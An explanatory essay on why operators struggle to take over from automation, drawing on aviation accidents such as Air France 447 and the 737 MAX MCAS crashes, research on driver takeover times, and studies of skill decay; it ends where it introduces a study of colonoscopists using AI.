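Bainbridge thought people could shut down a plant by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. But an aircraft keeps moving while its crew work out what is wrong. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, entered "R" in the flight computer for a nearby radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R was a beacon called Romeo, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. As Endsley recounts in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, the crew took more than a minute to notice and then spent several minutes trying to understand what had happened.

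The crew turned back towards Cali, but the aircraft had been descending the whole time. They knew their altitude, but there is no sign that they knew how close the mountains were. The computer's map showed their route clearly but not the height of the ground. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they had already recovered from the error they knew about. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

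### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had less than half as many flying hours as the other. At about 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what happened next from flight recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed. It published its final report in July 2012.

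| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The younger copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 02:10:16 | The older copilot says that they have lost the speeds, and then mentions the change in the aircraft's protections |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again, at 223 knots |
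| 02:10:51 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The younger copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speed displays are correct and agree, at about 185 knots |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The speed readings fail again and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 02:12:17 | The younger copilot pushes the nose down. The speeds come back and the stall warning restarts |
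| 02:14:28 | The recording ends |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). The A330's computers normally prevent this whatever the pilot does with the stick. When the computers rejected the airspeed readings, they switched to "alternate law", a set of control rules that in this case had no stall protection. Nobody had requested this mode change, and it happened just as the pilots took over.

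The pilots noticed immediately that something was wrong because the autopilot disconnected and set off a loud alarm, not because they spotted the airspeed error that had caused the disconnection.

Neither copilot then had a clear picture of what the aircraft was doing. It had begun to roll, and the younger copilot concentrated on that, moving his stick almost fully from side to side. He also pulled back, and the nose rose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The older copilot was looking for the fault, so at first he did not notice that they were climbing. It was night, and one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving an Airbus sidestick. When he noticed the climb, he told the younger copilot several times to descend. The younger copilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

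About ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, both copilots had recognised that something was wrong with the airspeed. The flight computers had already detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The screen instead listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The altitude alert, which warns that the aircraft has left its selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning, and the crew did not cancel it. Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but that exercise did not include messages like these, and neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

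Without a diagnosis, the younger copilot took contradictory actions. The BEA thinks he may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, since he reduced thrust and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. When the stall warning returned, he applied full thrust but kept the nose up. He may have been remembering the stall procedure for take-off, which uses full thrust and a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees. At 37,000 feet the engines could not provide enough thrust for that to work, and he needed to lower the nose. Guidance bars had also reappeared on his display, in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and neither pilot called out the new mode.

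Checking whether an action had worked was even harder. By design, the computers discard the angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and the stall warning stops without those readings. The warning therefore went silent while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the younger copilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling up again, which silenced the warning. Anyone judging by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

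The captain had the least information. He had been out of the cockpit for about ten minutes and had missed the climb. He returned just as the speed readings disappeared, when the aircraft was at roughly the altitude where he had left it but falling fast. The copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. He needed to ask what had happened and in what order, but there was hardly time.

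Nobody in the cockpit ever mentioned the stall warning or identified the stall. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that the problem had begun as a simple loss of airspeed readings. That fault cleared by itself after about a minute, before the captain came back. By then the danger came from the stall, which the younger copilot's inputs had caused.

The missing diagnosis cannot be the whole explanation, because other crews had survived without one. The BEA studied earlier cases in which aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise. None of those crews had performed the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Apparently their aircraft had stayed close to the intended flight path. At cruising height, a crew can wait for the readings to return if they keep the nose angle and thrust roughly unchanged.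 Knowing the aircraft's present state was therefore more urgent in this failure than knowing the cause.

The courts are still deciding who was to blame for the 2009 crash. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but in May 2026 a Paris appeals court found both guilty of corporate manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and both said they would appeal.

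### Hands on the wheel, but not yet in control

A driver has some advantages over a pilot at 35,000 feet, because the road is usually visible and a steering wheel works much the same way at any time. But a driver may have only a few seconds to respond. Researchers have run many experiments in which a car drives itself, then signals the driver to take over or encounters something it can't handle.

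Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to respond, usually by steering or braking. A car travelling at a steady 110 km/h would cover about 83 metres in that time.

That figure measures only the time until the driver first does something, not the time the driver needs to regain control. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note that researchers usually define this first action as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. They also cite studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations, which suggests that this movement is close to a reflex.

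The factors that slow this first response are largely physical. In studies that made direct comparisons, holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, or about 41 metres at 110 km/h, while looking at something else with the hands free added only 0.29 seconds, or about 9 metres. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of mentally demanding tasks on takeover time in their overall model.

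Mental load seems to matter more for how well drivers control the car after they take over. In one simulator experiment, drivers who had been doing a harder mental task while the car drove itself took longer to hold a steady position in the lane. Their driving took up to 22 seconds to return to normal, or about 670 metres at 110 km/h. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports that drivers took around 15 seconds, or about 460 metres, to resume control properly, based on their driving and eye movements. So a driver can respond within 3 seconds and still be driving badly 10 seconds later.

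An experiment with 16 drivers compared 5 seconds' warning with 50 seconds'. After the longer warning, drivers understood the situation better and had better control of their speed and distance from other traffic during the next minute. The study was small, but it fits Bainbridge's account of operators who need time before they take over.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. In the studies Zhang and colleagues compared, longer warnings lengthened the average takeover by 1.35 seconds. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton at Southampton University tested 26 drivers who were in no danger, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 58 to 785 metres in that time. The slowest driver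 might have been much quicker in an emergency.

Average takeover times also obscure the people most likely to crash. A few people respond much more slowly than the rest, and takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in this distribution, and that their analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well.

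There is still no agreed answer to how much warning a car should give. The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulated recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use 7 seconds, or about 214 metres at 110 km/h, although the 2013 study that made this figure popular found that drivers had low situation awareness with it. One study at 110 km/h compared 4 seconds with 8:

| Warning | Distance to the hazard | Average first response | Distance left after it |
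|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 122 m | 2.28 seconds | 53 m |
| 8 seconds | 244 m | 2.80 seconds | 159 m |

The researchers preferred an 8-second warning. Drivers used about half a second of the extra time before responding, and the rest gave them about 106 more metres of road in which to work out what to do. But drivers who get a very early warning and see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

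Nearly all these results come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four companies' automated vehicles, the average was shorter, at about 1.1 seconds. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so their average is weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a book would respond.

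### Startle

Although people in takeover experiments know that something is likely to happen, they respond about a second sooner to their second takeover than to their first, a difference of 31 metres at 110 km/h. In the few studies where drivers could see a takeover coming, they responded about half a second sooner than when they could not. Part of the improvement on the second takeover comes from practice, so these figures only roughly measure how much being unprepared slows drivers. A driver who has used a system for a year without trouble may be far less prepared than a volunteer in a simulator.

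Startle is the involuntary jolt that follows a sudden, alarming event such as a loud noise. Surprise is finding that something doesn't fit one's expectations, and it can last much longer. Inquiries often use the two words interchangeably, but startle and surprise affect recovery differently. Startle mostly disrupts the first action, while someone who stays surprised has trouble working out what is happening and why.

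The BEA attributed the younger copilot's excessive first inputs on Air France 447 partly to startle and to his lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude. Little happens in cruise, and the alarm came without warning. The BEA considered surprise at the autopilot disconnection normal for any crew. The copilot was also already uneasy, because he was worried about the weather and the captain had left without responding to his concerns.

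The BEA did not think startle explained why the pilot kept pulling the nose up. He may have been absorbed by the roll or the messages, or too overloaded to attend to the nose. He may also have still been trying to climb, as he had wanted to do before the trouble began, since clear sky was not far above. The BEA could not decide between these explanations because he never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

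Startle is therefore a reasonable explanation for the first few seconds but a poor one for the next four minutes. The evidence is also indirect, because a flight recorder stores a pilot's stick inputs but not how he felt. Startle is hard to study in simulators too, because pilots in training usually have some idea of what is about to fail.

### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

In 1995, the psychologist John Flach warned that blaming a crew's errors on lost situation awareness can be circular. Many people would say, for example, that the crew of Air France 447 lost situation awareness. The loss is supposed to explain why a crew acted wrongly, but the evidence for it is that they acted wrongly. Flach thought the term was useful for describing what happened but risky as a cause. Twenty years later, Sidney Dekker repeated the warning in *The danger of losing situation awareness*,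 this time about a model linking loss of awareness to complacency.

The usual reply to the charge of circularity is that researchers can measure situation awareness before anything fails. For example, they could pause a driving simulation to question the drivers, as in Endsley's method, then restart it and introduce a failure a minute later. The theory predicts that drivers who answered badly will also recover badly, so it would lose support if they recovered as well as the others.

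This answers the objection for experiments designed in that way, but it doesn't prove that poor awareness causes poor recovery. A tired driver, for example, might do badly at both. In the nuclear simulator study, crews with more automation scored higher on awareness but handled the failure no better. This suggests that the scores measure something other than performance, but it also weakens the case that what they measure determines how well people recover.

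The reply does not help with accidents, because nobody measured the crew's situation awareness beforehand. Endsley cites her own finding that situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88 per cent of airline accidents associated with human error between 1989 and 1992. Analysts had to infer that from what the crews did, which is the reasoning Flach warned about. An internal Air France safety review had the same trouble. It named situation awareness, decision-making and crew coordination as the main factors in many of the airline's incidents and accidents, but could not separate them.

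Investigators can avoid most of the circularity by naming the fact the crew was missing and explaining why. Saying that the Air France crew lost situation awareness is less useful than saying that the cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, or that the older copilot could not easily see his colleague pulling back on the stick. Investigators can check these details about the cockpit without assuming anything about the pilots' state of mind, and engineers can address them.

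*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, defends the concept of situation awareness by arguing that systems, rather than people, lose it. This fits much of what happened on Air France 447. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, the older copilot had noticed the climb, and the younger one was holding the stick, but nobody had connected these facts. The idea directs attention to how information moves between people and machines, but it can become circular if the only evidence that a system lost awareness is that it crashed.

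## Why does recovery depend on knowing what the machine decided and why?

An operator can see that something is wrong and still not know which remedy to use. Suppose an automatic controller keeps a tank half full by opening and closing an inlet valve. The operator sees that the tank is well over half full and still filling. Four faults could cause this.

| Fault | What is happening | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
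| Stuck valve | The controller is sending the signal to close, but the valve doesn't move | Shut off the supply further upstream |
| False sensor | The sensor reads low, so the controller keeps the valve open | Control the level by hand |
| Wrong target | Someone has entered 90 per cent instead of 50 | Correct the entry |
| Controller left in manual | The valve stays where someone last put it | Switch back to automatic |

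Suppose the four faults are equally likely, only one is present, and each takes two minutes to test for. An operator who tests for them in turn will find the fault after 2, 4 or 6 minutes. The fourth fault also takes 6 minutes, because three negative tests rule out the others. The average is (2 + 4 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 4.5 minutes.

If the display shows the target and the mode, the operator can check for two of the faults at a glance and tell the other two apart with one two-minute test. The average search time falls to one minute and the longest to two. If the tank will overflow in five minutes, an operator with this display always finds the fault in time, but one without it does so only half the time.

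The operator of a more complicated machine needs to know much the same things:

- its inputs, meaning the data it is acting on
- its goal
- the rule it is following now, which depends on its mode
- its authority, meaning what it can move, how far, and whether the operator can overrule it.

Authority matters even for the tank. If the operator closes the inlet valve by hand, the controller may open it again.

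Pilots came up with a similar list themselves. Barshi, Degani and colleagues recall in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the crews Earl Wiener watched in the first highly automated airliners wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got there and what it would do next.

### Faults that the automation hides

The tank's operator could see the level rising, but automation often corrects for a fault so well that nothing appears wrong. Bainbridge called this camouflage and warned that a trend may not become visible until it is beyond control.

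On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The thrust from the left side then turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further, until it reached its limit.

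The captain was watching the airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered it. Two people were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain's failure to monitor his instruments and his over-reliance on the autopilot. It said the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

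A simple example shows why this kind of takeover is so abrupt. Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft off course with a force that grows by one unit a minute, and the autopilot can push back with up to ten units. The aircraft flies straight for ten minutes, so its flight path gives no sign of trouble. If the autopilot then disconnects, the pilot has to supply all ten units at once. The position of the control wheel would have revealed the fault, but only to a pilot who knew what the autopilot was using the wheel for.

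### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. At about 2,000 feet, the left one read minus 8 feet. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, but the automatic throttle was using the left one. The automatic throttle is designed to reduce the engines to idle just before touchdown, and the false height triggered this.

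According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the crew were joining the glide path from above and needed to lose both height and speed, so they expected to see idle thrust. Van Paassen and colleagues note that once the aircraft was on the glide path, two automatic functions worked against each other. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the path while the throttle kept the engines idling, so the aircraft slowed well below the 144 knots the crew had selected. The only direct sign of the throttle's mode was the word "RETARD" on the displays, and the crew were busy with the landing checklist.

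The stall warning came at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but let go when the captain took over. The automatic throttle was still connected and pulled the levers back to idle. The engines reached full thrust nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover, and nine people died in the crash.

Boeing had not told pilots in its manuals that the throttle depended on the left altimeter even when they were using the right-hand autopilot. Boeing knew from earlier reports that a false height could idle the engines, but had decided this was not a safety problem because pilots would have enough warning to step in. The altimeter had malfunctioned in the same way twice in that aircraft's previous eight landings, without an accident.

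To save the aircraft, the crew needed to notice the falling speed and add thrust, which pilots learn early in their training. They also needed to know that the throttle was still connected and could undo the increase. They did not need to know about the altimeter. The Board asked the authorities to have the throttle's response to false heights corrected, and asked Boeing to make the altimeters more reliable.

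### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

Boeing relied on pilots in much the same way when it designed the 737 MAX. The new aircraft had larger engines, which changed how it handled with the nose high. Boeing added MCAS, the program later involved in both crashes, partly so that the MAX would handle like the previous model and pilots would not need new simulator training. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

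Pilots were not told about MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving it out of their manual, and the FAA agreed. The KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reviewed Boeing's reasons in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash. Boeing had argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal flying, and that existing procedures would deal with any failure.

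Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second lowest of four grades of hazard. That grade did not require the detailed analysis that could have shown how much harm a single bad sensor might do. The rating depended on what pilots would do, and the accidents contradicted several of Boeing's assumptions:

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise stabiliser movement they had not commanded | One crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds to deal with it, and another never identified it |
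| Pilots would quickly trim away heavy control forces | They did so inconsistently |
| Pilots would use the procedure for a runaway stabiliser | That procedure describes continuous movement, but MCAS stopped and started |
| Repeated activations would be no worse than one | Two activations without correction were enough to reach the nose-down limit |

These assumptions followed FAA guidance, including an expectation that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of MCAS's first activation, but this did not stop the system, which ran for 10 seconds before he used the electric trim.

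Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but in a way that made the fault easier to recognise. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the testers moved the stabiliser without simulating the bad sensor that would cause MCAS to move it. In the real flights the sensor also set off a stall warning and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the airline pilots had to explain several symptoms that seemed unrelated, instead of the one the test pilots faced.

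### Two Lion Air crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. An engineer had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The captain knew about the replacement. When the stall warning began to shake his control column at take-off, he compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer.

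The nose then kept going down. After 12 activations of MCAS, the captain decided he had a runaway stabiliser and switched off its electric motor. He later switched it on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. He landed safely in Jakarta after about 96 minutes, with the stall warning running throughout.

This crew had found a remedy without knowing the cause. The captain told the engineer in Jakarta about the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but did not mention the stall warning or that he had switched off the motor. The KNKT attributed these omissions to his not fully understanding how the symptoms were related. The engineer flushed the air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft with the bad sensor still in place.

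A message that the two sensors disagreed would probably have led the engineer to the fault. Boeing had intended all MAX aircraft to show this message, but because of a software error it worked only on those with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing had found the error and decided the fix could wait for the next software update.

The captain of the next morning's flight called for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not perform its memorised steps and took about four minutes to find the page. The checklist required pilots to compare the speed readings once the aircraft was steady and in trim, but MCAS kept it from reaching that state. It also required them to treat a reading as unreliable if it was off by more than 20 knots, but their two displays differed by only about 15.

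Meanwhile the captain kept the aircraft flying by trimming the nose up. Each time, MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later. He countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the trimming. The first officer's trim inputs were too short, so the nose-down movement accumulated. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

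Pulling back on the column normally stops automatic trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling. Barshi and colleagues point out that this made a predictable machine look unpredictable. Pulling back stopped the trim if the autopilot was moving the stabiliser but not if MCAS was, and the pilots could not tell which one was moving it. The ambiguity was the same as in the tank, but the pilots had much less time to resolve it.

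The crew would have had an easy remedy if they had known that MCAS did not activate with the flaps extended. Early in the flight the captain had the flaps extended again, and the activations stopped for almost two minutes. They resumed when the flaps went back up. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but the crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the nose-down movement.

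### The crew who knew about MCAS

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive explaining that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. It told pilots to switch off the stabiliser's motor and leave it off. Boeing also sent airlines information about MCAS. So when the left sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the crew "supposedly knew" about the system, as Barshi and colleagues put it.

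They moved the right switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, compared with 3 minutes 40 seconds for the crew from Denpasar. Two crews are too few to prove that the information made them faster, but it probably helped.

The nose was still trimmed down when the pilots switched off the motor. The switches disconnected the pilots' own electric trim as well as MCAS, leaving them with a hand wheel connected to the stabiliser by cables. The engines were still at take-off power, and at high speed the air loads on the tail make the wheel very hard to turn. The crew found the wheel did not work. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two very short nose-up electric trim inputs, which suggests they had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

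Knowing about MCAS helped the crew identify it, but they also needed to know how far it had already moved the stabiliser and what they would lose by switching off the motor. The FAA's directive included a note that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the control forces before switching off the motor. A pilot who read such a note months earlier may well forget it when a stall warning is shaking the controls.

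Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), EAIB, the Ethiopian bureau that led the inquiry, reported that MCAS documentation was missing. The NTSB called this finding misleading because Boeing had informed all MAX operators four months before the crash. France's BEA also thought the report had neglected the crew's performance, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). The criticism is reasonable, since thrust and trim were under the crew's control. But it doesn't show that sending pilots a document is enough to prepare them for a fault like this.

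### What changed after the crashes

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with new software and simulator training for pilots. According to Boeing, MCAS now works only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

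Van Paassen and colleagues count five conditions for the new MCAS to act, up from three for the old one, so the program is more complicated. But pilots need to understand less of it to survive a failure, because a single bad sensor no longer triggers it and they can overpower it by pulling back on the control column.

The NTSB also asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could set off before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. It wanted the FAA to apply this to other airliners too, since their designers may have made the same assumptions.

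### Experiments on knowing how a device works

The accidents suggest that pilots needed to know more about their machines, but they cannot show which knowledge would have helped. In 1984, David Kieras and Susan Bovair studied this question by teaching people to operate a small control panel with switches and lights. One group learned the procedures by rote, while the other first learned how the device worked, through a story in which the panel controlled a weapon on the starship *Enterprise*.

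People who knew how the device worked learned the procedures faster, remembered them better and carried them out more quickly. They were also much more likely to find a shortcut when a procedure was longer than necessary. In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair found that people with this knowledge could work out procedures that nobody had taught them.

A third experiment found that the useful part of the explanation was how the components were connected and which switch controlled which path for the energy. The story and the general principles behind the components made little difference. These were short laboratory studies of a simple device, so they are limited evidence about emergencies, but the result makes sense because someone who knows that power reaches a light through two switches can work out what to try if the light stays off, without knowing any physics.

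Fault-finding studies support the same conclusion. In 1977, Andrew Shepherd and colleagues trained people to diagnose failures in a chemical plant from its control panel. One group received no explanation of the plant, another learned the theory of how it worked, and a third learned both the theory and rules for narrowing down the cause. The groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. On new faults, the group taught the rules did best, and theory alone helped little.

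Nancy Morris and William Rouse reached a similar conclusion in a 1985 review of research on troubleshooting. It was more useful to teach people how to apply what they knew about the system, or to give them a procedure for the search, than to teach them theoretical principles. Teaching theory alone did not make them good at finding faults.

Bainbridge plausibly argued that this happens because people who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises have no framework that makes it meaningful and don't learn to recall it while working. Sarter and Woods found the same problem, called inert knowledge, in airline pilots.

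Speaking for Boeing at a London symposium, Mumaw (2000) said in *What's it doing now?* that pilots seemed to learn a limited set of automation procedures without an underlying model that would let them reason about the system. Their training taught them how to use the automation but too little about why and when to use it. He thought they needed a mental model that was "simple but complete".

### Can memorised procedures replace diagnosis?

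It may be better not to ask operators to diagnose anything in an emergency. Diagnosis takes time, people under stress do it badly, and a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. In the tank example, an operator who shut off the supply upstream would prevent an overflow whichever of the four faults was present.

Some evidence suggests that crews can recover without a correct diagnosis. The Lion Air crew flying from Denpasar survived by following a procedure for a fault they mistakenly thought they had. Following the emergency cards on HMNZS *Manawanui* would have returned the ship to manual control even though the crew had misdiagnosed the problem. Crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise survived by keeping nose angle and thrust roughly unchanged.

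The nuclear industry went furthest in reducing operators' need to diagnose a failure before responding to it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water while it was losing coolant through a stuck valve. Nuclear plants later adopted symptom-based procedures, which tell operators to use instrument readings to keep the reactor cooled and under control, without first deciding what has broken.

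Choosing the right procedure can still require a diagnosis. The Lion Air crew who crashed chose a reasonable checklist for the warnings they had, but it did not deal with MCAS. The runaway stabiliser procedure would have, but its description did not match what they saw. Lion Air's handbook warned pilots that "It is not possible to develop checklists for all conceivable situations".

Procedures also have gaps that the operator has to fill. In 1994, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis reported that nuclear crews using symptom-based procedures in difficult simulated emergencies still had to work out what was happening, because parts of the procedures did not fit the situation. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

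A procedure can also make the situation safe while leaving the fault in place. Shutting off the supply keeps the tank from overflowing, but the process that draws on the tank will soon run dry. The flight from Denpasar landed safely, and the next crew took off with the same faulty sensor.

Drilled responses and diagnosis work best in sequence. Bainbridge suggested that well-practised responses could "buy time" in failures that are not too fast, provided people understand the possible failures well enough to know the responses cover them. An operator with only seconds to act needs a drilled action that is safe for every likely cause. If she has several minutes, she needs to find the cause before that action stops working or does harm.

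### How much the operator needs to know

The operator needs enough detail to tell apart faults that require different actions, and to predict what the machine will do after each action. Further detail is optional during recovery. The tank's operator doesn't need to know whether the valve jammed because of rust or a broken spring, because both require the same action until someone can repair the valve.

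For the original MCAS, a pilot needed to know perhaps six things:

- It relied on one sensor, so a false stall warning could come with false nose-down trim.
- It acted only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.
- Pulling back on the column did not stop it.
- Electric trim stopped it, but it started again five seconds later.
- The cut-out switches stopped it completely, but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim.
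- Pilots therefore had to trim the nose up before using those switches.

This list is short, and it leaves out MCAS's code and the exact angle at which it acted. But the two accidents made the list much easier to write. Boeing's engineers had not considered how a bad sensor, repeated activations and several alarms would combine, so they could not have warned pilots about that combination even if they had described MCAS in the manual. They could still have told pilots what input MCAS used, when it acted, and how to stop it.

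## Do operators keep the knowledge and skill that a takeover needs?

Even a pilot who remembered all six facts about MCAS would have had to work out which fault she was facing and trim the aircraft by hand. At a takeover, an operator may lack any of three things:

- manual control, such as flying an aircraft or steering a car smoothly
- the thinking skills of diagnosis and planning, such as working out which instrument is wrong or what has to happen next
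- knowledge of the automation's limits, such as the conditions in which it stops working.

Operators can lose all three through disuse. Someone who learned the job after the automation arrived may never have had them.

Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has spent years only monitoring a plant may control it like a beginner, because the size and timing of adjustments are especially likely to suffer without practice. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target.

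She gave two reasons thinking skills also suffer. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, which is why most of us remember little of a subject we passed at school. They also develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. An operator whose automation rarely fails gets little chance to use the knowledge or learn from the results.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her time were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who supervised them, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, a newly automated plant will seem safer than it is until its first supervisors retire.

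### Flying by hand and thinking ahead

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but the automation does much of the work while they watch. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged about 17,800 hours of flying experience.

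In the handling tests, pilots followed a programmed route by hand, with or without steering guidance bars. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the bars off, yet most flew well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10 per cent of cases when flying by hand and 2 per cent with the autopilot, but the difference was not significant. They had more trouble when abandoning an approach and climbing away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

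The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had trained to do this, but none still practised it. Almost all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without error.

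The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults, and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
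| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed something odd, but many did not check a working instrument across the cockpit. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the first stall warning sounded, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, unlike the younger copilot of Air France 447. Even so, half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

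The study supports the 1971 finding that thinking skills suffer more than handling. It does not prove that automation caused the loss, because nobody had tested these pilots before they flew automated aircraft. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on the three faults, which is a little surprising if disuse was the problem. (The training may have covered only a few familiar failures.)

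Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits the researchers' explanation, but easily distracted pilots might also navigate badly no matter how much skill they had kept.

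Bainbridge seems to have been more right about thinking skills than about manual control. But these pilots had thoroughly learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future pilots who get less of that training.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a flexible camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off.

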